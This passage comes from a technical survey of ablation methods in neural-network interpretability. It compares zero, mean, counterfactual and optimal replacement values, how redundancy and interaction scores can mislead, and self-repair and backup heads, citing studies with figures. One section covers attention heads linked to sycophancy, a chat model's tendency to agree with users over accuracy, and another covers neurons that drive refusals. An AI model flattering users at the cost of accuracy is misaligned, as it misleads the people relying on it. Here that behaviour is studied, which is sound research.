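| Duplicate pair | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Main and backup | 0, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Worker and idle | 1/2, 0 | 1, 0 |

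When x is no, a false "yes" from either duplicate is enough to make A OR B answer yes. This damage shows that the output responds to both components, but an experimenter who concluded that both were indispensable would miss the redundancy. In the main-and-backup pair, B is off for both inputs when the network is intact, so its counterfactual value is the same as its normal value and replacing it changes nothing.

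Zero ablation of a duplicate tests whether the network needs the component, while counterfactual ablation tests whether the network uses it, and with redundancy the answers can differ. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, found such a case in small language models whose modules exchange messages through a shared channel, the workspace. One module tracks who holds each object and another tracks where each person is. In one example, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. They replace the first module's message with its message from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module ignores the message, the model answers "room". If the message already contains the other story's answer, the model answers "kitchen". If the second module looks up Bill in its own memory, the model answers "hospital".

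In four models with no other route between the modules, the transplanted message produced the "hospital" type of answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without the transplant. He and Wu also trained models with a second route. Zeroing the workspace in these models made it seem almost unnecessary, but the transplant showed that they were still using it. Zero ablation alone could therefore have led an experimenter to conclude that the workspace was unused.

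Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, turn the difference between the two kinds of ablation into a score. They replace a component's output once with zero and once with its output on a donor prompt, and measure the change in Y, the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. For each replacement,

sensitivity = average of (Y before − Y after)² / (2 × variance of Y across prompts).

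They then subtract the sensitivity to zeroing from the sensitivity to swapping. A positive result means that wrong content disturbs the output more than missing content does. Because the changes are squared, an ablation that raises the right answer's logit counts as much as one that lowers it by the same amount, so sensitivity measures influence rather than damage.

On factual questions, the first MLP block of GPT-2 small was 2.31 times as sensitive to swapping as to zeroing. It ranked first among the model's 24 attention layers and MLP blocks under swapping, but ninth under zero ablation. Its sensitivity to swapping fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the replacement output came from a prompt about the same relation, such as citizenship, but only to 0.172 when it came from a prompt about the same subject. So at the position where the model answers, this block mainly carries information about the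 kind of fact requested.

Spoofing can also imitate redundancy. Suppose two components each output 5 on every input, and the network works normally as long as their sum is at least 5. Zeroing either one does no harm, but zeroing both breaks the network, as it would if they were duplicates carrying the same information. Mean-ablating both would change nothing, because their outputs are constant and carry no information about the input. By Li and Janson's definition, all of the damage from zeroing them is spoofing. Whether the two components are redundant depends on whether supplying a constant counts as performing a function.

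Replacing outputs with their means can create a false impression of redundancy if the test inputs are too alike. If x is yes on every test input, each voter's mean is 2, and an experimenter can replace all nine voters' outputs without changing any answer, because the means already produce a yes.

### Replacing several outputs at once

Joint ablation adds another source of spoofing, because the replacement values can contradict each other as well as contradicting the intact components. In a language model, the replacement value for one head might carry names from a sentence about Anna and Tom while the value for another carries names from a sentence about Alice and Bob, a combination that no real sentence would produce.

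Independent donors did much less damage than a shared donor for the voters, but they can do more when later components need their inputs to match instead of averaging them. In one such network, A and B both copy x, and the network returns their shared value if they agree and an error if they don't. Resampling A alone causes an error half the time. Resampling both from one donor gives a wrong result half the time, when the donor's value differs from x. With two independent donors, A and B disagree half the time and agree on the wrong value a quarter of the time, so the failure rate is 3/4.

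A joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects is a common sign that two components compensate for each other, but contradictory replacements can produce the same excess in components that do unrelated work. Spoofing, in which a replacement passes on misleading information, can raise the effects of the single ablations until no excess remains. Taking every replacement in a set from one donor input avoids contradictions within the set, but then all the replaced components shift the network's output towards the donor's answer together.

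Optimal constants can reduce contradictions if the experimenter chooses them jointly, but the best constant for A alone may not be the best when B is also ablated. A full ablation curve would require a new search at every step, and comparing all subsets would require one for each subset. Li and Janson therefore could not use optimal constants with circuit-finding methods that test many candidate sets one by one.

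One method searches for a circuit and the optimal constants at the same time. It works on edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches one later component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. An experiment on this model compared replacement values by searching for the best indirect object identification (IOI) circuit of a given size with each one and ablating all the other edges. For circuits of 1,000 edges, the damage with optimal constants was 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. The behaviour therefore seems more concentrated in a small part of the model when measured with optimal constants than with resampling.

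The handmade IOI circuit also compares better with other circuits under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size does only 29% less damage. With the other replacement values, circuits with fewer edges do 84–85% less damage than the handmade one. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing by the ablated edges caused much of the handmade circuit's apparent incompleteness.

A less favourable explanation is that the search, which adjusts the constants to make the remaining circuit work, may bring into use mechanisms that the intact network doesn't rely on for this task. Li and Janson acknowledge this, but think a network is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms that could do a complex task, since they would waste capacity. Their argument is weak for studies of redundancy, and for IOI in particular, because Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads there.

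### One circuit, many scores

The same choices affect faithfulness, the usual test of a circuit's completeness. Faithfulness is the share of the logit difference that remains when an experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit (87% for the IOI circuit). A high score suggests that a few components are enough, and a low one suggests that many others contribute. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes to the method in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

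Wang and colleagues had replaced ablated outputs with counterfactual means. When Miller and colleagues resampled instead, faithfulness fell, although the drop was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components, not edges. Faithfulness also fell when they ablated every token position instead of sparing the positions that belong to the circuit. It rose substantially when they ablated edges instead of whole components. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with edges and specific positions, gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Computing the mean over more sentences also raised the scores.

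Scores also varied widely between prompts. A few outliers had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit can match the model on average without matching it on many individual sentences. As with ablation curves, an experimenter should therefore report the average, the spread and the ablation method together.

### Comparisons in newer models

Later comparisons on much larger models show a similar pattern. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested three replacement values on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For each task, drawn from one of four domains, they replaced the outputs of the 0.1% of MLP neurons that seemed most important. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain.

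| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With all three methods, the neurons mattered more for their own domain than for the others, so the main finding doesn't depend on the replacement value, but the size of the effect does. Someone who saw only the 1.8-point loss from mean ablation might think the model had plenty of spare neurons for physical reasoning, while the 14.9-point loss from counterfactual ablation would suggest the opposite. The domain that suffers most also changes, from formal reasoning under counterfactual and mean ablation to language under zero ablation.

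Han and colleagues attribute the larger losses from counterfactual replacement to actively misleading values, since each altered prompt has a different right answer from the original. Their method of choosing neurons probably contributes too, because it estimates the effect of counterfactual replacement and so favours neurons for which that effect is large.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zero-ablated circuits for six tasks in five models and compared each circuit with a random set of components of the same size and mix of component types. Their score is the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit minus the accuracy lost by ablating the random set, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The subtraction removes some of the general disruption that zeros cause, provided that the disruption is similar in both sets.

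Li and Subramani found that circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were not specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit with one method of finding circuits, and by 5.4 points more with a second. For circuits made of individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Zeroing whole MLP blocks might break a model on any task, which alone could explain the lack of specificity, so they repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

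### The case for zero ablation

Zero ablation remains common despite these problems, and there are arguments for it. It needs no dataset, so the replacement value does not depend on the test inputs. It also removes information that is constant across those inputs, whereas resampling and mean ablation preserve it. In the IOI task, the model has to determine that a name should come next before it can choose the right one. As Miller and colleagues point out, zero ablation is suitable for finding a circuit that includes this first step, and mean ablation for finding one that chooses the name once that step is done.

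A tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a program, instead of training, illustrates the difference between resampling and zeroing. At each position, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves this connection unchanged and so excludes it from the circuit, while zeroing erases the positions and so includes it. The correct circuit therefore depends on the ablation method, even though the program is fully known.

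Another argument for using zero is that it is often close to a component's normal output. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that most neurons inside attention heads have values spread roughly symmetrically around zero. They replaced the values of random sets of these neurons with zeros, means, resampled values or peaks (each neuron's most common value). Mistral 7B, a language model, predicted 60% of next tokens correctly when intact. When half of the neurons were replaced, its accuracy was 51% with peaks, 50% with means, 48% with zeros and only 18–27% with resampled values. The resampled values came from runs on random characters, random tokens or machine-written text, so this was a harsher test than resampling from the same task. In an image classifier, zeros, means and peaks gave almost the same accuracy. Zero may therefore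 be a reasonable choice for such neurons, but this doesn't extend to whole heads or MLP blocks, whose typical output may be far from zero.

Zero is also a natural replacement value in networks trained with dropout, because they learn to function with randomly zeroed units. Li and Janson agree that zero ablation measures deletion more accurately in such networks. However, they expect dropout to spread the same computation over more components, so training with dropout to get a more accurate measurement would also increase the redundancy being measured.

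The main objection to zero ablation is that the zero point is arbitrary. Suppose each of nine voters writes 2 for yes and 0 for no, and the network answers yes if the total exceeds 9. Adding 1 to every vote and 9 to the threshold gives a second network that carries the same information and gives the same answers. When all nine vote yes, the first network fails once five voters are zeroed, because the total falls from 18 to 8. The second fails after only three, because its total falls from 27 to 18, which doesn't exceed its threshold of 18. Under mean ablation, both networks fail only when all nine voters are ablated.

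An engineer who deletes a component to make a network smaller can leave a constant in its place, which adds almost nothing to the network's size or computation. Li and Janson note that some pruning methods already do this. Zero ablation would overstate the harm from that kind of deletion, though it seems the natural choice when nothing replaces the component, since the component then writes nothing.

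The effect of an ablation can be hard to interpret when zero is the only replacement value tested. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed groups of about five to ten attention heads in two DeepSeek models trained to reason step by step. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions cut the score to 0 on all four benchmarks. One was GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam on which even guessing would score above 0, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing heads from the corresponding circuit raised the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 40% to 50%. Repeating the ablation with mean values would help show whether the smaller model needed the information its heads carried about each question, or only the constant part of their output.

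## Does removing two components together do more damage than removing each alone?

If either of two components, A and B, can compensate for the loss of the other, removing one does little harm but removing both does a lot. The simplest test for a redundant pair is therefore to compare the damage from removing both with the damage from removing each alone. This requires measuring performance four times: with the network intact, without A, without B, and without both. The results are easy to misread. Some papers treat joint damage greater than the sum of the individual damages as evidence of redundancy, while others treat it as evidence of the opposite. The choice of performance score can also produce either result from components that don't affect each other.

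### The interaction and the ratio

The interaction between A and B is

I(A, B) = E({A, B}) − E({A}) − E({B}),

and many papers report a ratio instead:

R(A, B) = E({A, B}) / [E({A}) + E({B})].

If the single effects have a positive sum, R is above 1 exactly when I is positive. The interaction also equals [E({A, B}) − E({A})] − E({B}). The bracketed term is the damage from removing B when A is already gone, so the interaction measures how much more damage removing B does when A is missing than when A is present.

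The table gives both quantities for the example networks and for an AND pair, in which A and B both copy x and the network answers yes only if both output 1. As before, the replacement value is zero and the score is accuracy.

| Network | E({A}) | E({B}) | E({A, B}) | Interaction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate pair (A OR B) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | undefined |
| Main and backup | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | undefined |
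| AND pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worker and idle | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Two of the nine voters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The AND pair has a negative interaction because losing either component breaks the network, so losing the other does no further damage. The ratio is undefined for the duplicates because their single effects are zero. Single effects in real networks are rarely exactly zero, but the ratio for good substitutes can still be very large, and a small measurement error can change it a lot.

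The duplicate pair and the main-and-backup pair give identical results in all four conditions, just as they had identical ablation curves. An experimenter can tell that one component can replace the other, but not whether it was already performing the same function before the other was removed.

Counterfactual replacement values do distinguish these two networks. Replacing both components flips every answer in either network, an effect of 1, while the single effects found earlier add up to 1 for the duplicates and 0.5 for the main and backup. The interactions are therefore zero and +0.5. But the AND pair now also has an interaction of zero, the same as the duplicates. Both zeros are averages of opposite results. For the duplicates, the interaction is +1 when x is yes and −1 when x is no, and for the AND pair the signs are reversed.

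Any two of the nine voters have an interaction of zero because the other seven are enough. A pair test therefore misses redundancy that appears only when a larger group is removed.

### Substitutes and overlapping effects

Tomaszewski computes the interaction with the formula above and interprets a positive value as redundancy and a negative one as synergy, an effect that needs both components. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, and Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, use the ratio and interpret values below 1 as redundancy. A ratio below 1 corresponds to a negative interaction, so they would classify a pair as redundant where Tomaszewski would classify it as synergistic.

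The disagreement arises because "redundant" covers two relations. Components are substitutes if either can perform the same function when the other is missing. Removing one then does little damage, but removing both does a lot, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects. Components have overlapping effects if removing either one damages the same thing. Removing A then leaves less for the removal of B to damage, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum.

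Two components in a chain can have overlapping effects even though the network needs both. Suppose A copies x, B copies A, and the network outputs B. Removing either component breaks the network, and removing both is no worse, so the ratio of the joint damage to the sum of the individual damages is 0.5. A ratio below 1 is therefore not evidence that a network can do without one of the components.

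The opposite rule, that a joint effect smaller than the sum of the single effects indicates redundancy, is correct for adding components but not for removing them. With both duplicates ablated, accuracy is 0.5. Restoring either one raises it to 1, and so does restoring both, so the joint gain (0.5) is less than the sum of the single gains (1). Restoring one component of the AND pair gains nothing and restoring both gains 0.5, so the joint gain is greater than the sum. The rule's validity for adding components may explain why ablation studies came to use it.

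*Hedonic Neurons* has a formula that matches one convention and an explanation that matches the other. In this work, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) group neurons in language models that score how well a document matches a search query. If ℓ is the model's score, their measure for neurons i and j is

φ(i, j) = −average of [ℓ(without both) − ℓ(without i) − ℓ(without j) + ℓ(intact)].

Since damage is a fall in the score, φ equals the interaction. For an OR pair, whose score stays at 1 until both neurons are missing, φ = −(0 − 1 − 1 + 1) = +1. For an AND pair, whose score drops to 0 when either neuron is missing, φ = −(0 − 0 − 0 + 1) = −1. But Chowdhury and colleagues interpret a positive value as synergy, in which "neurons cooperate to produce information neither could alone", and a negative value as redundancy. That description of synergy fits the AND pair, whose φ is negative.

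| Paper | Quantity | Verdict on an OR pair | Verdict on an AND pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaszewski | Joint effect minus sum | Redundant | Synergistic |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Joint effect minus sum | Synergistic | Redundant |
| Jain and colleagues | Joint effect divided by sum | Synergistic | Redundant |
| Kendiukhov | Joint effect divided by sum | Synergistic | Redundant |

Chowdhury and colleagues build groups of neurons with high φ and find that ablating one of these groups does three to five times as much damage on new test data as ablating a group formed by ordinary clustering. They take this as evidence that the neurons in a group work together. But a group of substitutes would produce the same result, because the remaining neurons can do the job of the missing ones until the whole group is removed.

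The score is computed immediately after the MLP block that contains the neurons, using a weighted sum of the block's output and the residual stream. Neurons in one block contribute to that sum separately, so φ should be zero for every pair. The reported synergy is not zero, so the actual computation presumably included a nonlinear step that the formula omits.

### How the choice of score changes the answer

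Suppose a network chooses between two tokens, and components A and B each add 2 to the logit difference in favour of the right one. Neither component responds to the other. The table shows the damage in two situations. In the first, the intact logit difference is 4, so the network is confident. In the second, other components pull the intact difference down to 0, so the network is undecided. Loss is the negative log probability of the right token.

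| Score | Intact 4: one removed | Intact 4: both removed | Ratio | Intact 0: one removed | Intact 0: both removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.101 | 0.482 | 2.38 | 0.381 | 0.482 | 0.63 |
| Loss | 0.109 | 0.675 | 3.10 | 1.434 | 3.325 | 1.16 |

The two components' contributions add in logits, but in probability the components look like substitutes when the network is confident and like overlapping components when it is undecided. When the network is confident, the probability is high enough that the first removal barely lowers it. When the network is undecided, the first removal takes away most of the remaining probability, so the second can lower it only a little further.

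A similar problem affects scores that combine changes in many outputs. Suppose removing A shifts one output by 1 and removing B shifts a different output by 1. Measured by the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the damage is 1 for each removal alone and √2, or 1.41, for both together. The ratio of the joint damage to the sum of the separate damages is 0.71, although the two effects are unrelated. With three such components, the ratio is √3/3, or 0.58.

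KL divergence needs a different benchmark because, for small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change in logits, so doubling the change quadruples the divergence. Suppose the network is undecided between two tokens and two components each contribute 0.2 to the logit difference. The KL divergence is 0.0050 after removing either one and 0.0199 after removing both, which is 1.99 times the sum of the separate divergences. If the two contributions instead have opposite signs, removing both changes nothing and the ratio is 0.

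| Score | Two equal changes in the same direction | Two equal, unrelated changes | Two equal, opposite changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the change | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Squared length, or KL divergence for small changes | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All of these ratios come from plain addition, without any component covering for another.

Every interaction score depends on a null model, an assumption about what the joint effect would be if the components were independent. One null model adds the losses, and another multiplies the shares of performance that survive each removal. Suppose removing A leaves 80% of a network's performance and removing B leaves 50%. Adding the losses predicts that 30% will remain without both, while multiplying the surviving shares predicts 40%. If 40% remains, a researcher who adds the losses will report overlapping effects, while one who multiplies the shares will report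 none. Multiplying the shares is the same as adding their logarithms, so choosing a null model is equivalent to choosing a scale. Researchers can at least check whether the interaction has the same sign in logits, probability and loss.

### Interactions in DNABERT-2 and SmolLM2

Some measured interactions are too large to dismiss in this way. *Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) studied rows of the matrix through which an MLP block writes its output. Zeroing a row stops the block from writing to one number in the residual stream. The rows chosen had unusually large outputs in DNABERT-2, a transformer trained to fill in hidden pieces of DNA sequences, and in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model.

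The table gives the increase in loss, in absolute terms for DNABERT-2 and as a percentage of the intact loss for SmolLM2.

| Pair of rows | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2, layer 9: 264 and 294 | 0.022 | 0.006 | 2.040 | 72 |
| SmolLM2, layer 7: 227 and 161 | 699% | 287% | 867% | 0.88 |
| SmolLM2, layer 7: 227 and 749 | 699% | 2.2% | 773% | 1.10 |
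| SmolLM2, layer 7: 161 and 749 | 287% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 0.007 |

The interaction in DNABERT-2 is +2.01. Loss can exaggerate an interaction, but probably not this much. In a two-token example, adding logits could produce these numbers only if the intact model gave the right answer a probability above 99.99%. DNA is much less predictable than that. Another DNA model in the study has an average loss of 6.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.2%.

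When Tzanakakis and colleagues halved both rows instead of zeroing them, the interaction was only +0.05. If later layers multiplied the two signals, halving both would cut the interaction to a quarter, about 0.5. The much steeper drop suggests a threshold, as with the nine voters. Half of each signal, or all of one, is nearly enough, but the model fails when both are removed. Substitution would explain this pattern well, although the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism.

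They also ablated larger sets drawn from ten rows of DNABERT-2 and tried to predict the damage. A model with a separate contribution for each row explained 58% of the variation in damage across held-out sets. Adding a term for each of the 45 pairs raised this to 79%, and the largest pair term was for rows 264 and 294. With halved rows, summing the measured single effects predicted the damage slightly worse than using the average damage as the prediction for every set.

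The strangest result involves rows 161 and 749 of SmolLM2. Removing row 161 alone nearly quadruples the loss, but removing both rows does almost no damage. A low ratio conventionally indicates redundancy, so these rows count as almost perfectly redundant, even though the model performs far worse without row 161 when row 749 remains. An error in restoring the weights between runs could have caused this pattern, so Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the measurements with separately written code and got the same values.

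Tzanakakis and colleagues leave the cause of this interaction open. Row 161 could be cancelling something harmful that row 749 writes, but simple cancellation would require the two rows to point in opposing directions, and they are the most closely aligned pair among the layer's 200 largest rows, with a cosine similarity of 0.395. Row 749 interacts positively with row 227, so the sign of an interaction depends on the pair, not on a single component or the layer.

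### Ratios of 0.74 and 0.59 in a single-cell model

Kendiukhov tested learned features in Geneformer, the gene-activity model. Most of the features in each test belonged to the same biological pathway, such as cell division. The median ratio was 0.74 for 20 pairs, and the mean ratio was 0.59 for seven triplets. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases as more features are removed together and that each feature sufficiently represents what its pathway contributes.

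If each feature were sufficient on its own, removing one would do almost nothing, and the effect of removing them together would exceed the sum of their individual effects. In the triplet experiment, the joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 cases and fell below it in 94%. These results fit overlapping effects much better than substitution. Each triplet took its features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so they may form a chain in which the first feature helps to activate the next.

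The figures may not even show overlap, because they are close to the 0.71 and 0.58 that unrelated effects produce under a Euclidean norm. Kendiukhov instead calculates the ratio separately for each downstream feature using Cohen's *d*, the mean change divided by a standard deviation. The methods section doesn't specify which standard deviation, and the choice affects how to interpret the ratio.

Suppose removing A changes a downstream feature by μ on average, with a standard deviation of σ across cells, and removing B has an independent effect of the same size. Removing both changes the feature by 2μ, with a standard deviation of √2·σ. If *d* divides by the standard deviation of the changes, then

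R = [2μ/(√2·σ)] / [2μ/σ] = 1/√2 = 0.71.

The same calculation for three features gives 1/√3, or 0.58. If *d* instead divides by the downstream feature's ordinary variation, which the ablations may barely affect, independent effects give a ratio of 1, so ratios of 0.74 and 0.59 would indicate real overlap.

The one triplet that mixed two pathways gives some support to the arithmetic explanation. Its ratio was 0.56, so it showed at least as much apparent redundancy as the triplets from a single pathway. But in some triplets, removing the third feature added almost nothing once the first two were removed, with a median contribution as low as 0.006. If the features were independent, the third would still add √3 − √2, or about 0.32, of a single feature's effect. The features in at least those triplets probably do overlap, unless their single effects were tiny.

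A ratio that falls as more features are removed together is not evidence that redundancy is deepening. The ratio is 1 for a single feature by definition. It would fall to 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triplets if the features overlapped completely, but also if they formed a chain in which every link was indispensable.

### Sycophancy heads

Jain and colleagues looked for attention heads involved in sycophancy, a language model's tendency to put agreeing with users ahead of accuracy. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model, to play one of three agreeable characters: one seeking warmth, one seeking approval and one avoiding conflict. They then zeroed heads and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's output.

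For the warmth-seeking character, the paper describes three pairs of heads as strongly redundant and calls the heads substitutable backups. The ratios of joint effect to summed single effects for these pairs are 0.16, 0.24 and 0.28. But a ratio below 0.5 means that removing both heads changes the output less than removing the more important one alone. In the most extreme pair, the single effects sum to 0.015, so one of them must be at least 0.0075, yet the joint effect is only 0.002. Removing the second head largely reversed the effect of removing the first. If the heads were backups for each other, the damage would instead appear when the second was removed.

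Opposing contributions would explain it. If one head pushes the output one way and another pushes it back, removing both leaves the output nearly unchanged. Jain and colleagues also describe three pairs as synergistic, with ratios from 1.43 to 1.74. For small changes in KL divergence, two contributions that simply add can give any ratio from 0 to 2, depending on their direction and relative size. All six pairs fall in that range, so their ratios could come from ordinary sums of aligned or opposed effects. A signed score, such as a logit difference, would help distinguish the explanations.

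The results for larger groups depend heavily on which heads are included. Removing the six highest-priority heads together had 0.17 to 0.24 times the sum of their individual effects, depending on the character. For two of the three characters, that was about the effect of removing one average head from the group. Jain and colleagues conclude that the six compensate for one another almost entirely. When four more heads were also removed, the ratio of joint to summed effects rose to between 0.96 and 1.48, and the joint effect was 12 to 22 times as large as with six. Simple addition could also produce this jump if the first six heads mostly cancel and the other four don't.

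### Pairs of neurons

Many methods score neurons one at a time and assume that their effects add. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, tested this assumption on MLP neurons that influence whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. Their score F is the average logit of words that typically begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the average logit of words like "Sure". If ΔF is the change after ablation, their measure of non-additivity is

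ε = |ΔF(both) − ΔF(i) − ΔF(j)| / |ΔF(both)|.

Liu and colleagues took the 15 highest-ranked neurons in each of four models and tested all 105 pairs in each model. They measured how far the joint effect of removing a pair departed from what the single effects predicted, a quantity they call ε. In Qwen3-4B, the average ε was 0.022, so the single effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.064 for neurons in the same layer and 0.259 for neurons in different layers. In the other two models, ε was between 0.74 and 1.48, but the single effects were so small that they attribute these values to noise.

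The low values are good evidence that the strongest refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B act separately, but weaker evidence against redundancy in general. The Qwen3-4B figure includes only pairs in which at least one neuron had a substantial effect alone, which excludes perfect duplicates. In the two models with tiny single effects, either substitution or noise could make ε large. Repeating the runs on new prompts could distinguish the two, since a real interaction would keep its sign. The formula discards that sign by taking absolute values, so an OR pair and an AND pair both score exactly 1.

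Neurons in the same layer have additive effects on that layer's output, because they all receive the same input and none can respond to another's removal. Liu and colleagues argue that these neurons should therefore be additive, but the final score also depends on what later components do with the layer's output. The two duplicates in the OR pair don't respond to each other either, and their interaction comes entirely from the OR that follows. Rows 264 and 294 of DNABERT-2 also belong to a single layer.

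A low average can also hide a few important exceptions. In Tomaszewski's synthetic network, adding up the effects of removing each component alone predicted the damage from removing untested pairs with an average error of 0.004, because most pairs were unrelated. On a smaller set chosen to include redundant and synergistic pairs, the error was 0.054, nearly 14 times as large.

Testing every pair to find the exceptions is impractical when there are many components. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, but about 680 million pairs of MLP neurons. Experimenters who test only the components with the largest single effects will tend to miss substitutes, because removing one substitute alone has little effect. Tzanakakis and colleagues found the DNABERT-2 pair because they had chosen rows by the size of their output. Experimenters can also remove a group already known to matter and look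 for components whose effects then grow, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers in GPT-2 small.

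## How are components found that matter only after others have been removed?

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads while checking whether they had missed any heads similar to the three name movers they had identified in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their original search with the name movers ablated and found other heads that raised the logit for "Mary" in their place.

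The remaining heads compensated in two ways. Some that had contributed little to the right answer now contributed a lot. The negative name movers suppressed "Mary" less, and one of them (10.7) began to promote it. Both responses count as self-repair, in which a behaviour partly recovers after an ablation because later components change what they do, but only the first involves components taking over the work of the removed heads.

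The discovery also showed that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour while leaving out components, as it would if it included only one of the duplicate pair. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a completeness test, which ablates the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model and checks whether the two still perform alike. Their IOI circuit did well when they chose the heads at random or by class. But a greedy search found sets of heads whose ablation made the two differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete even with its eight backup heads.

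### The Hydra effect and self-repair

To measure compensation, researchers compare a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to a logit through the residual stream. The total effect, which an ablation measures, also includes any changes in later components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the gap between the two:

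self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had already measured compensation for whole attention layers. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. After ablations in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. In some examples, a later attention layer contributed much more than usual. They called this the Hydra effect.

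The ablated layer's direct effect explained the most variance in the compensation, 92%, at layer 23 of 32. But almost all of the response to that ablation came from MLP blocks that normally lower the top token's logit and now lowered it less. The 92% is therefore mainly evidence of this reduced suppression, not of other attention heads taking over.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text in several models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. They traced part of the repair to a small number of neurons. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last MLP block offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Such neurons often opposed the head when it was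 intact and did so less after it was ablated. Different neurons responded on different prompts.

Nobody has established why networks self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing parts. Chinchilla self-repairs despite being trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, though it might still encourage self-repair. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream may hold a draft prediction whose remaining error each layer corrects. A later head would then do a task whenever earlier heads had left it undone. As evidence, they report that the IOI backups sometimes copy names in general text without any ablation. The backups also start copying names on IOI prompts when they receive the input that normally goes to the name movers. A backup for one task may therefore be an ordinary component in another.

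### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned the search for backups into a ranking method called conditional co-ablation, which doesn't need to know the right answer to each prompt. The experimenter supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers. The method then scores every other component u as follows:

1. Record the intact network's logits, then ablate u alone and record them again. The difference, d(u), is the effect of u with the primary set present.
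2. Ablate S and record the logits, then ablate S and u together and record them again. The difference, d(u | S), is the effect of u with the primary set removed.
3. Calculate the size of each difference and subtract the first from the second:

score(u) = size of d(u | S) − size of d(u).

The size of a difference in logits is its variance across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact network. A difference that adds the same amount to every logit has size zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. For small changes, the size is about twice the KL divergence.

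The score resembles the interaction between A and B, with the primary set in place of A and u in place of B, except that it ignores the direction of the effect. (The change from d(u) to d(u | S) adds up all the interactions between u and members of S, including those that involve several members at once.)

All candidates share the two reference runs, so scoring *n* candidates takes 2*n* + 2 forward passes over the prompts. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name movers, so scoring them all takes 284 passes, or 283 if the intact logits are already available. Testing each head with each name mover separately would take 567 passes and miss interactions that involve more than one name mover.

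### Why scores from the intact network can fail

Gong and colleagues' proof that such scores can miss a backup uses a small constructed network. Let q be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is removed. Two candidates have activations b and n, both equal to 1 unless ablated. The logits are

base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w,

where w is a fixed pattern of logits. The candidate with activation n plays no part in the formula.

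1. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating either candidate therefore changes nothing.
2. The sensitivity of the logits to b is (1 − q) · w, which is also zero while q is 1. Their sensitivity to n is always zero.
3. The candidates therefore match in activation, sensitivity and single effect, so these scores cannot separate them.
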